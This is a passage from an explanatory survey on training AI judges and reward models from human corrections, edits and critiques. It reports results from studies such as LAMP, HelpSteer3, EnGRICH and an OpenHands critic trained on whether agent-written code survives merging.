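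Several research groups have trained critics on variations of this test. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the revised code in a sandbox. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps a critique only if the model itself finds no errors in the critique's correction. For work with no checkable answer, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has a generator write several revisions from each critique and scores the critique by whether a judge prefers those revisions to the original.

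A reward can also depend on more than the result. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) defines one reward based only on whether the revision is better than the draft (1 for better, 0.5 for about equal, 0 for worse). It defines another based on the task, draft, critique and revision together, which depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether that weakness is what improved. Corrections make this easier to judge, because the accountant's edit is independent evidence of what was weak.

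If the aim is a better score and not a critique for people to read, a filter that doesn't need a revision takes less work. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a model write several critiques of both outputs in a preference pair, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. They kept the pair only if the preferred output had the higher average score, then refined the critiques by summarising them or keeping the best ones. The resulting judge, which writes a critique before it gives its score, was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than ordinary reward models and prompted judges. The preference labels came from public datasets and from answer checks on math problems, not from corrections, but an original output and its corrected version would fit the same procedure.

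Yu and colleagues trained the judge mostly on critiques at first and moved to the scores only in the last pass through the data. They did this because the judge benefited from many critiques, but its scoring tended to overfit (memorise the training pairs) after more than one pass.

### Rubric items from many corrections

One correction yields a narrow rule, such as "this quarter's revenue is $4.6m". Fifty corrections from the same finance team might yield general rules, such as "check each growth rate against the totals in the accounts" or "don't give a cause for a change unless the source material supports it". A developer can add these rules to the grading instructions of a general-purpose model. People can read the rules and delete the ones they disagree with.

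*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns rubrics from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages. A model first drafts a rubric from the comments. Each item includes when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from neighbouring items, and examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage. A judge scores how well each prediction matches the reviewer's comment, from 0 to 10, and another model revises the items that led to bad predictions. Each prediction lists the items it relied on, so the revising model can split an item that is too broad without changing the ones that work.

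On unseen documents, the average match score was 2.90 with no rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the full method. Giving the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric scored 3.97. Most of the improvement came from the first draft, and repeated refinement added 0.27 points.

The average combines very different results from the nine tasks. Only two used comments that reviewers had written in real work, on research proposals and student essays, and there the rubric added 0.4 and 0.7 points. In the other seven, the researchers had built the comments from an existing rubric, which made a rubric easier to recover, and the average gain was 2.4 points. The test also identified the passage the reviewer had commented on, whereas a judge has to find the faulty passages itself.

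Corrections without comments can still produce rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model compare better and worse outputs and propose criteria that explain the difference, then discards any rubric that doesn't reproduce the human preference. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts criteria from one pair at a time and compresses them into a small set that covers as many cases as possible. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar approach to images and groups related criteria. For the revenue correction, checking for agreement with the human preference isn't enough, because the criterion "prefer 'increased' to 'rose'" also picks the right sentence. It would take many corrections to show that this criterion rarely helps elsewhere.

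Lambert writes that judges that give verdicts in words have tended to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports the opposite for its rubric-based judge on four benchmarks, with the preferences used to refine the rubric kept separate from the test data. A developer who derives a rubric from corrections needs to keep those corrections separate from the test data too.

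### Judges that reason before their verdict

Another option is to train the judge to write out its reasoning but reward it only for its conclusion. The judge gets the accounts and the two versions of the revenue sentence, in random order, then reasons and picks a version. It earns 1 point for picking the accountant's version and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write example reasoning for it to copy.

In a common form of this training, the judge answers the same question several times, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the judge answers eight times and picks the corrected sentence in six of them. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes the six correct lines of reasoning more likely (+0.25 each) and the two incorrect ones less likely (−0.75 each). If all eight answers are right, every difference is zero and the judge learns nothing,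 so corrections the judge already gets right are of little use.

*JURIST* (2026) trains a code judge this way, using test results to determine which program is correct. *J1* (2025) trained its judges entirely on synthetic preference pairs and reports that they beat other language-model judges on five benchmarks. *OpenReward* (2025) describes how J1 extends the method to prompts without a checkable answer by turning them into judging tasks that have one. A correction also turns office work into a judging task with a checkable answer, because the record shows which of two sentences the accountant preferred.

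The extra reasoning may be worthwhile. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used reasoning judges to train generators and found that the generators were better when the judges reasoned for longer.

The weakness is that a judge can earn the point half the time by guessing, and more often by preferring the sentence with the more human style, even if its written reasoning is nonsense. A developer with correction records can require more of the judge, such as naming the words that the accountant changed. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards its critic both for the right verdict and for a critique that leads to a better revision, and found that imitating example critiques was not enough to make a critic thorough.

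### Why small edits teach more precisely

The revenue correction changes the figure, the stated cause, and the wording, but a preference pair records only that the corrected version is better. Any one of these changes, or any combination of them, could explain the preference, which makes seven possible explanations. If the accountant had changed only the figure, there would be one. In a full rewrite, nearly every word differs, so the judge could learn to reward length or tone.

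The math is clearest for a judge that scores every token and averages the scores. In the pair where only "$4.8m" has become "$4.6m", both sentences have nine words, counting each word as one token. If the judge gives the eight shared words the same scores in both sentences, those scores cancel. The difference between the two averages is then (r("$4.6m") − r("$4.8m"))/9, so training acts only on the figure. In the accountant's full correction, the sentences have eleven and nine words, so the scores of the shared words no longer cancel exactly. Training can then reduce the loss partly by changing the scores of words the accountant didn't change.

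Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, use this argument to justify training on minimal edits, but admit they have no rigorous proof of it. A language model scores each word based on the words before it, so changing a figure can alter the scores of all the words that follow.

A developer can split a correction into a chain of single changes, fixing the figure first, then the cause. The developer can label the change from "rose" to "increased" as a tie, which teaches the judge that the difference doesn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on a similar mixture. Some of its pairs differ in one quality that matters, and others are tied because their difference is irrelevant to the question.

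If a language model does the splitting, someone should check that it changed nothing else. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for finding out what reward models respond to, reports that language models asked to rewrite one feature of a text also fixed its typos, which distorted the estimate of that feature's effect. People also fix typos when asked to change something else.

### What the experiments on small edits found

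*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) directly compares small edits with full rewrites, though for training a generator rather than a judge. Four annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and marked the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. The same model then repaired the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of each answer to the end. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers, with the two versions in each pair differing by a single change.

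The researchers trained copies of the model on different kinds of pair, and people compared the copies' outputs on 40 new prompts. The table gives Elo ratings, which rise with the share of comparisons won.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate answers, one preferred | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first repair | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully repaired one | 277 | 1612 |
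| Single repairs sampled from the whole chain | 277 | 1620 |
| All single repairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

The gap between all single repairs and ordinary preference pairs corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons and is barely statistically significant. The gap between all single repairs and full rewrites corresponds to about 53% and is not significant. With equal numbers of pairs, single repairs and full rewrites were only 8 points apart. The study is therefore decent evidence for collecting repairs instead of choices between two answers, but weak evidence that the repairs should be small.

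Pairs made from only the first small repair scored lower than full rewrites, by 182 points under an automated judge. These pairs are less varied because the first repair always fixes the earliest disliked passage. A developer who splits corrections to train a judge should use changes from all parts of the text.

The finding about annotation time probably carries over to judges, because it concerns the annotators. Marking passages and choosing the better answer took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, and yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. But those ten pairs are less useful than ten independent corrections. Lambert recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT team had people rank several outputs for each prompt. When the team shuffled the resulting pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted. Averaging the pairs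 from each prompt into one update reduced the problem, and the same treatment makes sense for pairs from one correction.

CH-Wang and colleagues also warn that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it. If a report gives the revenue figure twice and the first repair fixes only one instance, the report contradicts itself. A judge trained on that pair would learn that the contradiction is an improvement. Changes that depend on each other should therefore stay together.

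One of their difficulties was that direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train a generator on pairs without a separate reward model, sometimes ruined the generator when the two texts were nearly identical. This is less relevant to judges, because a reward model that only outputs a score doesn't generate text.

The older experiment by Xu and colleagues did train a judge, along with a generator. They took the less preferred answers from an existing dataset and had Claude-2, a language model, improve them with minimal edits, though they present the method as suitable for human editors. A reward model trained on the edited pairs scored the better answer higher 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original pairs.

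That gain probably doesn't measure general judgement, though it would be enormous if it did. The paper describes the test data only as "the evaluation set". If that set contained pairs that Claude-2 had edited, the reward model could have done well by recognising Claude-2's style.

The results for the generator were more modest. Generators trained with the edited data beat a fixed reference model in 51.2% of comparisons when the judge scored whole answers and 51.6% when it scored each token, compared with 46.5% for ordinary training. Nearly all of the improvement came from the edited data, and the 0.4 points from scoring each token are well within the margin of error. Claude also decided the comparisons, which may have favored generators trained on Claude-2's edits. For a developer with human corrections, the most useful part of the study is its loss function, which applies to a judge. The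 study's accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a judge trained on human corrections would do.

### Combining targets

A developer can combine more than one target. Misra and colleagues trained generators on the edits of simulated users who fixed every problem. New summaries needed edits totaling 1.08 times their length after training on preferences alone, 0.54 after training on the corrected text alone, and 0.21 after training on both losses at once. On emails, the combination was no better than preferences alone, and with users who fixed only some of the problems it was clearly worse (0.49 against 0.34), so developers need to check the balance between the losses for each kind of work.

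*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) combines several targets to train a judge of grammar corrections. The loss is a weighted sum, L = L_pair + αL_critic + βL_span. L_pair is the pairwise loss on the overall score. L_critic applies the same kind of loss separately to grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. L_span trains the judge to tell whether a correction has fixed the marked errors. The weights α and β set how much L_critic and L_span count.

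Errors are marked only during training. In use, the judge reads an unmarked sentence and its proposed correction. A judge of revenue reports could learn the same way. It would see the accountant's edits marked during training, and afterwards would read only the accounts and a new draft.

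## How well do judges trained on commissioned edits and critiques perform?

A developer who can't wait for users to correct enough outputs can pay people to do it. Four studies give an idea of how well judges trained on commissioned feedback perform. One used edits by creative writers, and another used edits of chatbot answers that NVIDIA commissioned. The other two used written critiques of chatbot answers, which aren't corrections but contain the reasons that corrections usually lack.

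### A judge of prose trained on edited paragraphs

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained models to judge writing quality on LAMP, a corpus of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a version edited by a creative-writing master's student. The paragraphs are fiction and non-fiction, 150 to 400 words long, with about eight edits each. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers used 1,000 pairs for training, 67 for tuning and 215 for testing.

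They compared three ways of using a pair. A pairwise judge reads both versions and picks the better one. A scalar judge reads one version and predicts its score. A combined judge learns both tasks. They trained each kind of judge from two base models. ModernBERT-Large is a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't write it, and Llama 3.1 70B is a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters.

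The main test used 4,729 pairs of texts from five sources and measured how often each judge preferred the text that people had preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | AI vs human (1,120 pairs) | Long stories (144) | LAMP test set (1,206) | Human vs human (300) | Chatbot answers (1,959) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, combined | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
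| ModernBERT, scalar | 100.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| ModernBERT, pairwise | 99.5 | 54.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 46.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, combined | 94.8 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 60.6 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3, untrained | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
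| GPT-4o, untrained | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

The best judge averaged 74.3% accuracy, about 9 points more than any model that hadn't learned from LAMP. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, largely because it favored AI prose, and it picked human writing over AI writing only 7.5% of the time. Putting five examples in its prompt raised its average to 54.3%, and more examples didn't help. The general-purpose models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

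The average gives 144 long stories as much weight as 1,959 chatbot answers. If every pair counted equally, the best judge would score about 70%.

The weighting also affects the comparison between pairwise and scalar training. ModernBERT scored 73.4% with scalar training and 67.7% with pairwise, but nearly all of that gap comes from the 144 long stories. On the other four sources, the scalar judge averaged 71.6% and the pairwise judge 71.1%. With Llama, pairwise training scored higher, at 57.6% to 47.9%. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either method. Scalar training also requires somebody to score both versions of each edited text.

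Llama did much better when the training data included explanations. LAMP's editors hadn't recorded any, so two professional writers wrote five examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote similar explanations for the training pairs. Adding these to the training input raised the pairwise Llama judge's accuracy from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though the judge didn't have them during testing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then had nine professional writers check the best judge on new text. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on LAMP's edits, revised each draft 20 times. The researchers discarded any revision that the judge scored below the draft. Three writers then ranked each draft against its highest-scoring revision and a random one. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random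 revision and 2.26 for the draft.

Across these comparisons, the writers agreed with the judge 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its two scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart. A developer using such a judge should probably treat small differences in score as ties.

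Training on edits also limits how well a judge can recognise excellent writing. LAMP contains only AI paragraphs and their edited versions, so before comparing AI models with award-winning authors, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by such authors to the training data and scored each one 10. Most sets of corrections will also lack excellent writing, since people stop editing once a draft is good enough.

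A more serious worry is that the judge may have learned only to spot human phrasing, because a person edited the better version in every LAMP pair. Pangram detects only that, and its average was slightly higher than o3's. The writers' rankings are some evidence that the judge learned more, because every text they ranked came from an AI. But the revisions came from models trained on the same edits, so they probably differed in the ways the judge had learned to notice. On ordinary chatbot answers, where neither text is human, the best trained judge scored 51.0%, barely above chance. Those labels are public votes and may be noisy, but o3 still scored 59.6% on them. For a company that wants to rank its AI's everyday outputs, the chatbot result is the most relevant in the table.

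### NVIDIA's feedback and edit models

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set of edits collected at NVIDIA. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries worked on answers that open models had given to real users' requests. The requests covered general topics, science and code, and some were not in English.

Three to five people commented on each answer in 2 to 10 sentences, without help from a language model. NVIDIA kept the three comments that agreed most closely on how helpful the answer was, because outliers tended to be mistaken. Other annotators then edited the answers based on the comments. They skipped answers that most commenters had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and answers that most had called unhelpful, because those needed rewriting from scratch. After cleaning, the dataset had comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

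NVIDIA trained three models on this data, all built on Llama 3.3 70B:

- The feedback model reads a request and an answer, then writes comments. In the terms used here, it is a critic.
- The edit model reads the answer with up to three comments and rewrites it.
- The edit reward model scores an edit by how well it acts on the comments.

Some of the edit reward model's training data came from an annotation problem. Early on, some editors disagreed with the comments and made the changes they thought were needed instead. When the researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements, the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suggest this was probably because editors had an incentive to overlook faults that would take a long time to fix. These editors' changes shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while the edits that replaced them added 33. This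 left 3,274 answers with both a bad edit and a good one. The researchers used the ordinary pairwise loss to train the edit reward model to score the good edit above both the bad edit and the unedited answer.

The unedited copies addressed a specific failure: an edit model trained only to imitate the human edits returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed to clear problems. This may be because most of an edited answer is identical to the original, so copying it gets most of the words right. The copying stopped once NVIDIA trained the edit model further against the edit reward model. A judge trained on commissioned edits was useful here, although simple code could also detect an unchanged answer.

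The study's main results measure the whole system on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests with automated scoring. One round of comments and editing raised NVIDIA's own 70-billion-parameter model from 85.0 to 87.0, and Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. When NVIDIA's model commented on and edited its own answers instead, it scored 84.6. An edit model trained without comments scored 84.5. These scores are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the safest conclusion is that neither alternative helped. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the edit model trained without comments scored higher than the one trained with them (67.4 against 64.4), so comments seem to matter mostly when the request is hard.

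The system gained more when NVIDIA ran it many times for each request. Choosing the best of 16 answers with an existing reward model gave a score of 88.5. With about the same amount of generated text, the system wrote eight answers, edited each in response to a larger set of comments and chose among the edited versions, which gave 91.0. Replacing only the judge that made the final choice with a newer model added 1.7 points, for a score of 92.7. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in March 2025, scored 92.3.

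Many of the feedback model's comments described an answer without suggesting any improvement, and the researchers estimated that only about two of the three comments given to the edit model were useful. To get enough useful comments, they generated up to 64 per answer and ranked them by how many words like "however", "improve" and "lack" each contained. They concede that this is an inefficient use of computing power.

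NVIDIA also had human annotators compare the full system's answers with the plain model's on 50 requests. They preferred the full system's answer on 16 and the plain model's on 7, rated 21 about the same, and marked 6 as invalid. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

The study's edit reward model can't assess a new output, which is the study's main limitation for anyone who wants a judge. The model needs a set of comments and an edit made in response to them, and it learned to judge whether the edit follows the comments, not whether the result is good enough to use. The Arena Hard scores also combine the effects of the critic, the editor and the final selection.

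### The right verdict for the wrong reason

NVIDIA's feedback model learned to comment by imitating people. Many other judges that write critiques learn only from a reward for their final verdict, the method described earlier for judges that reason before deciding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, measured how often such judges reach the right verdict with a bad critique.

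In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and picks the right one. Its critique, however, calls both answers factually correct and praises the better answer's structure, whereas the human annotator had marked the worse answer down for historical errors. Training that rewards only the verdict would give this judge full reward despite its mistaken critique.

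Faulty reasoning is more likely to produce the right result in a choice between two answers than in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number. On held-out examples from NVIDIA's data, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. A critique counted as flawed if it shared too few main points with the human one. A judge that found a real fault the person had missed would also count as flawed, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

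The researchers' remedy was to reward the judge for agreeing with the human critique as well as the human verdict:

- a wrong verdict earns 0;
- a right verdict earns 1;
- a right verdict whose critique matches the human one earns 1 + λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

Output in the wrong format earns −1. A language model decides whether the judge's critique matches the person's by listing the main points of each and calculating F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's points that the person also made and R is the share of the person's points that the judge also made. The critiques match if F1 is above 0.5.

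Suppose the accountant's two main objections to the revenue draft were that the total is wrong and that nothing supports the stated cause. If a judge mentions the wrong total and complains about the word "rose", P and R are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5 and the judge gets no bonus. If it makes both of the accountant's points and also complains about "rose", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so it gets the bonus.

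GPT-5 mini was better at checking whether a judge's reasoning was sound when it had a human critique for comparison, though skipping the human critique would be cheaper. On 49 critiques checked by hand, it gave the right answer for 42 when it compared main points with a human critique, and for 24 when asked directly. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the human critique contained information the model couldn't supply itself.

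Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique. In an early experiment, the researchers rewarded the judge's critiques on pairs that had a human critique, and only its verdicts on the rest. This worked less well than ignoring the human critiques, and they attribute the result to conflicting rewards. So they trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without a human critique. They had to keep training this model alongside the judge because it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

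The critique reward improved accuracy modestly. The researchers report that their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points, but the first average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. Across all seven, the averages are 63.4% and 61.6%, a gain of 1.9 points. Accuracy improved on every benchmark, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, slightly below the 74.6% that GPT-5 scored with no special training.

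The critique reward made a bigger difference when the judge had to choose among several outputs. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, the accuracy of the verdict-only judge's choices fell from 76.3% to 75.0% when the number of candidates increased from two to eight. With the critique reward, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 86.0%. The verdict-only judge's decline resembles the one Cobbe and colleagues saw when their verifier chose from too many solutions.

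It isn't clear how well the method works on other models. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran it on two different base models and found almost no benefit over rewarding verdicts alone. The method scored 66.3% against 65.9% on one model, and 67.2% against 67.4% on the other. They were testing a rival method and used their own implementation and fewer training pairs, so this isn't an exact replication. But it is the only independent check among the four studies, and the original gain was small.

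### Turning critiques into criteria

Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Tencent, argue that the Alibaba method wastes most of what a human critique contains by reducing it to a single reward. Their method keeps the individual points. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques from NVIDIA's data. From these critiques they built a way to check the judge's reasoning on all 60,000:

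1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turns each human critique into a short rubric of key points about the two answers.
2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such a rubric from the request and the two answers, without seeing the critique.
3. Another small model, the verifier, checks the judge's critique against the rubric. It labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect.

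If a critique matches m rubric points, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is q = 2m/(2m + u + 2e). Suppose the judge compares the revenue draft with another draft, and the rubric has three points: the first draft's total is wrong, its stated cause has no support, and the second draft's figures agree with each other. A critique that makes the first point, omits the second and contradicts the third scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. If the judge's verdict is right, the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the critique also makes all three points correctly, the reward is 1.5.

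The rubric also helps when all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. The attempts then earn identical rewards, so the judge learns nothing from them. In these cases, Li and colleagues show the judge one of its failed critiques with the verifier's labels, but not the right verdict, and let it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one.

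The rubric generator also continues to train, which extends the criteria to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. On those pairs, it gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques that reached correct verdicts above critiques that reached wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the reward also depends on whether its rubric ranks critiques that reached the same verdict in the same order as the human-derived rubric.

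Li and colleagues tested the method on two base models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques and verdicts | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Added reward for similarity to human critiques (the Alibaba method) | 66.3 | 67.2 |
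| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points on both models. Imitating the human critiques helped the larger model much less and made the smaller one slightly worse. EnGRICH also improved the critiques. In the 12-billion-parameter judge, 17% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the reward for critique quality.

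Most of the benefit seems to depend on extending the criteria to pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues used rubrics only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the larger judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with verdict-only training. When they stopped the rubric generator from learning after its initial training, the average fell to 66.7%. A developer who collects critiques for a fifth of its data and uses them only on that fifth may therefore see no improvement over verdict-only training.

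One of the seven benchmarks is the set of 1,959 chatbot comparisons used to test the judge trained on LAMP. That judge scored 51.0%, and the two EnGRICH judges scored 61.2% and 65.2%. The base models and training data were very different, so these scores don't show that critiques are better training data than edits. Gemma3-12B scored 59.6% on the same set without further training.

The main doubt about EnGRICH is how much of its gain comes from the human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference rubrics and labelled the verifier's training examples, while the verdict-only judge had no such help, so some of the gain may come from a large model teaching a small one. Results improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, but each extra critique also brought another rubric from Qwen3.7-Max. Separating the two effects would require a version in which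 Qwen3.7-Max writes the rubrics without seeing any human critiques.

### From critiques to corrections

Rewarding a judge for the reasons it gives should help at least as much with corrections as with ordinary preferences, because it would discourage the judge from guessing and from picking the version that sounds more human.

EnGRICH needs people only to list the points a good critique should cover. A language model could derive that list from a draft and its corrected version, so EnGRICH could in principle run on corrections, but none of the four studies tried this. The nearest evidence is from LAMP, where Claude's explanations of other people's edits greatly improved the Llama judge. However, nobody checked whether those explanations matched the editors' actual reasons, and the much smaller ModernBERT judge did better without explanations.

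One difficulty is that corrections, unlike most critiques, don't show what mattered. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared ways of matching critiques and found that counting only the decisive points worked better on average than counting all of them. Doing the same with corrections would require knowing the reason for each change.

Critiques also cover strengths, because an annotator who compares two answers can explain why the better one is good. Points derived from corrections would cover only faults.

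### Edits against comparisons at equal cost

None of the four studies shows that edits train a better judge than plain comparisons for the same money. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their judge learned from 1,000 edited pairs and scored 14 points higher than Skywork, which learned from tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons. But Skywork's training data came from general chatbot use, so the gap could be due to subject matter rather than the edits. A fair test would have the same creative writers spend as many hours choosing between AI paragraphs as they spent editing.

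Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA addressed a different question by comparing editing with and without comments. The two critique studies do isolate the value of adding critiques to a fixed set of preference pairs. However, a developer could use the time spent writing critiques to collect more comparisons. If writing a critique tripled the time needed for a comparison, 12,000 critiques would take as long as 24,000 extra comparisons. Li and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 pairs, so their results don't show whether 84,000 plain comparisons would have worked as well.

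CH-Wang and colleagues recorded more encouraging annotation times, but their annotators only marked the faulty passages and left the repairs to a model. Professional editing like LAMP's, with about eight changes per paragraph, must take far longer than choosing between two paragraphs, so it would have to produce a correspondingly better judge to justify the extra time.

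## How well do judges trained on corrections from everyday use perform?

Corrections from everyday use cost a developer almost nothing, but most logs contain no clear verdict on the output. The most detailed attempt to train a judge on such logs comes from OpenHands, which makes an AI coding agent. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 38,000 conversations between the agent and its users. The judge scores a stretch of the agent's work and flags likely faults, so it is partly a reward model and partly a critic.

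### Linking conversations to merged code

A developer may ask an agent for several things in one conversation, and the agent may do some of them well and others badly. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each conversation into segments. A segment runs from a user's request until the agent declares the job finished. Any reply from the user starts the next segment, though it may well contain a complaint about the previous one.

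To find out what happened to the agent's code, the researchers traced segments to commits and commits to pull requests. The version-control program prints an identifier whenever an agent creates a commit, so they searched the logs for those identifiers. If a link was ambiguous, they left the segment unlabeled.

They used two outcome proxies (later events that suggest an output was good). One is whether developers merged the pull request. Every segment linked to that pull request gets the same label, even if a developer deleted one segment's code before merging. The other is code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the merged change:

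survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines added or modified by the segment's commits

Suppose a user asks for a login page and the agent makes two commits, one of 80 lines and one of 20. The user replaces 30 faulty lines from the first commit and merges the result. The merged code keeps 70 of the agent's 100 lines, so survival is 0.7. The merge label is 1, as it would be if the user had changed nothing.

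Code survival is therefore a rough measure of how much people corrected, though it also falls when requirements change. A line that somebody moves to another file counts as lost too. Because survival is measured only up to the merge, a bug that turns up a week later doesn't lower it.

### Labeling the other 97%

Of the 150,290 training segments, 8,203 had a merge label and only 4,266, or just under 3%, had a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label every segment for 24 features:

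- Thirteen cover the agent's mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times.
- Nine cover the user's reply, including whether the user corrected the agent, asked it to undo something or sounded annoyed.
- Two cover technical failures, such as a network outage.

Language models proposed the features by comparing successful and unsuccessful sessions, and human experts combined and refined the proposals. o3 labeled segments using the agent's work and any reply from the user, without information about whether the code was merged or survived.

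Corrections were a poor predictor of success. In real sessions, the success rate was 13 percentage points lower when the user asked the agent to remove or revert something. It was only 3 points lower when the user corrected the agent, which could be due to chance, and almost unchanged when the user complained. This is probably because most corrections affect only a few lines and leave the rest in place. A judge trained only on whether work survives could therefore learn which work people throw away, but much less about the errors they fix.

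To make the judge, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the features and the outcome at the same time. The training loss includes the feature predictions for every segment and the outcome predictions for labeled segments. If an agent skips the tests and nobody opens a pull request, the judge can still learn to recognise skipped tests. It learns how such faults relate to success from the labeled segments.

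They tried three training targets based on how many lines survived. The first is 1 only if every line in a segment survives, the second is 1 if at least half do, and the third is the fraction that survive. The login page, where 70% of the lines survived, would get 0, 1 and 0.7 respectively.

The judge could process up to 64,000 tokens. Segments averaged 38,000, but at least a tenth exceeded that limit, so the researchers cut off the beginning of those segments. This may have removed the user's request.

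### Real use against benchmarks

Wang and colleagues measured how well the judge predicted outcomes for new segments from real use. They also measured how well it chose among eight attempts at a problem from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which automated tests decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. The SWE-bench evaluation used only the 148 of 500 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

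| Training | AUC on real use | Success of chosen attempt, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 45.6 |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1 |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1 |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6 |
| Survival and features, all lines must survive | 0.69 | 73.8 |
| Survival and features, half must survive | 0.54 | 72.1 |
| Survival and features, exact fraction | 0.51 | 45.6 |
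| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9 |

The judge trained only on benchmark data did slightly worse than guessing when tested on real use. Passing a benchmark's tests seems to have little to do with whether developers keep the code. However, this judge also had far less training data than the others, only 4,238 benchmark sessions.

Adding features raised the AUC with one of the three survival targets but lowered it with the other two and with merge labels. Each AUC on survival comes from 1,083 test segments and is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so some of the improvement from 0.65 to 0.69 could be due to chance. Survival's lead over merging also depends largely on the features. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a summary for the company's users, compares 0.69 for survival with 0.58 for merging, both from judges trained with features. Without features, the figures are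 0.65 and 0.64. The survival and merging figures are also hard to compare because each judge was predicting a different outcome.

### Why a modest judge can still choose well

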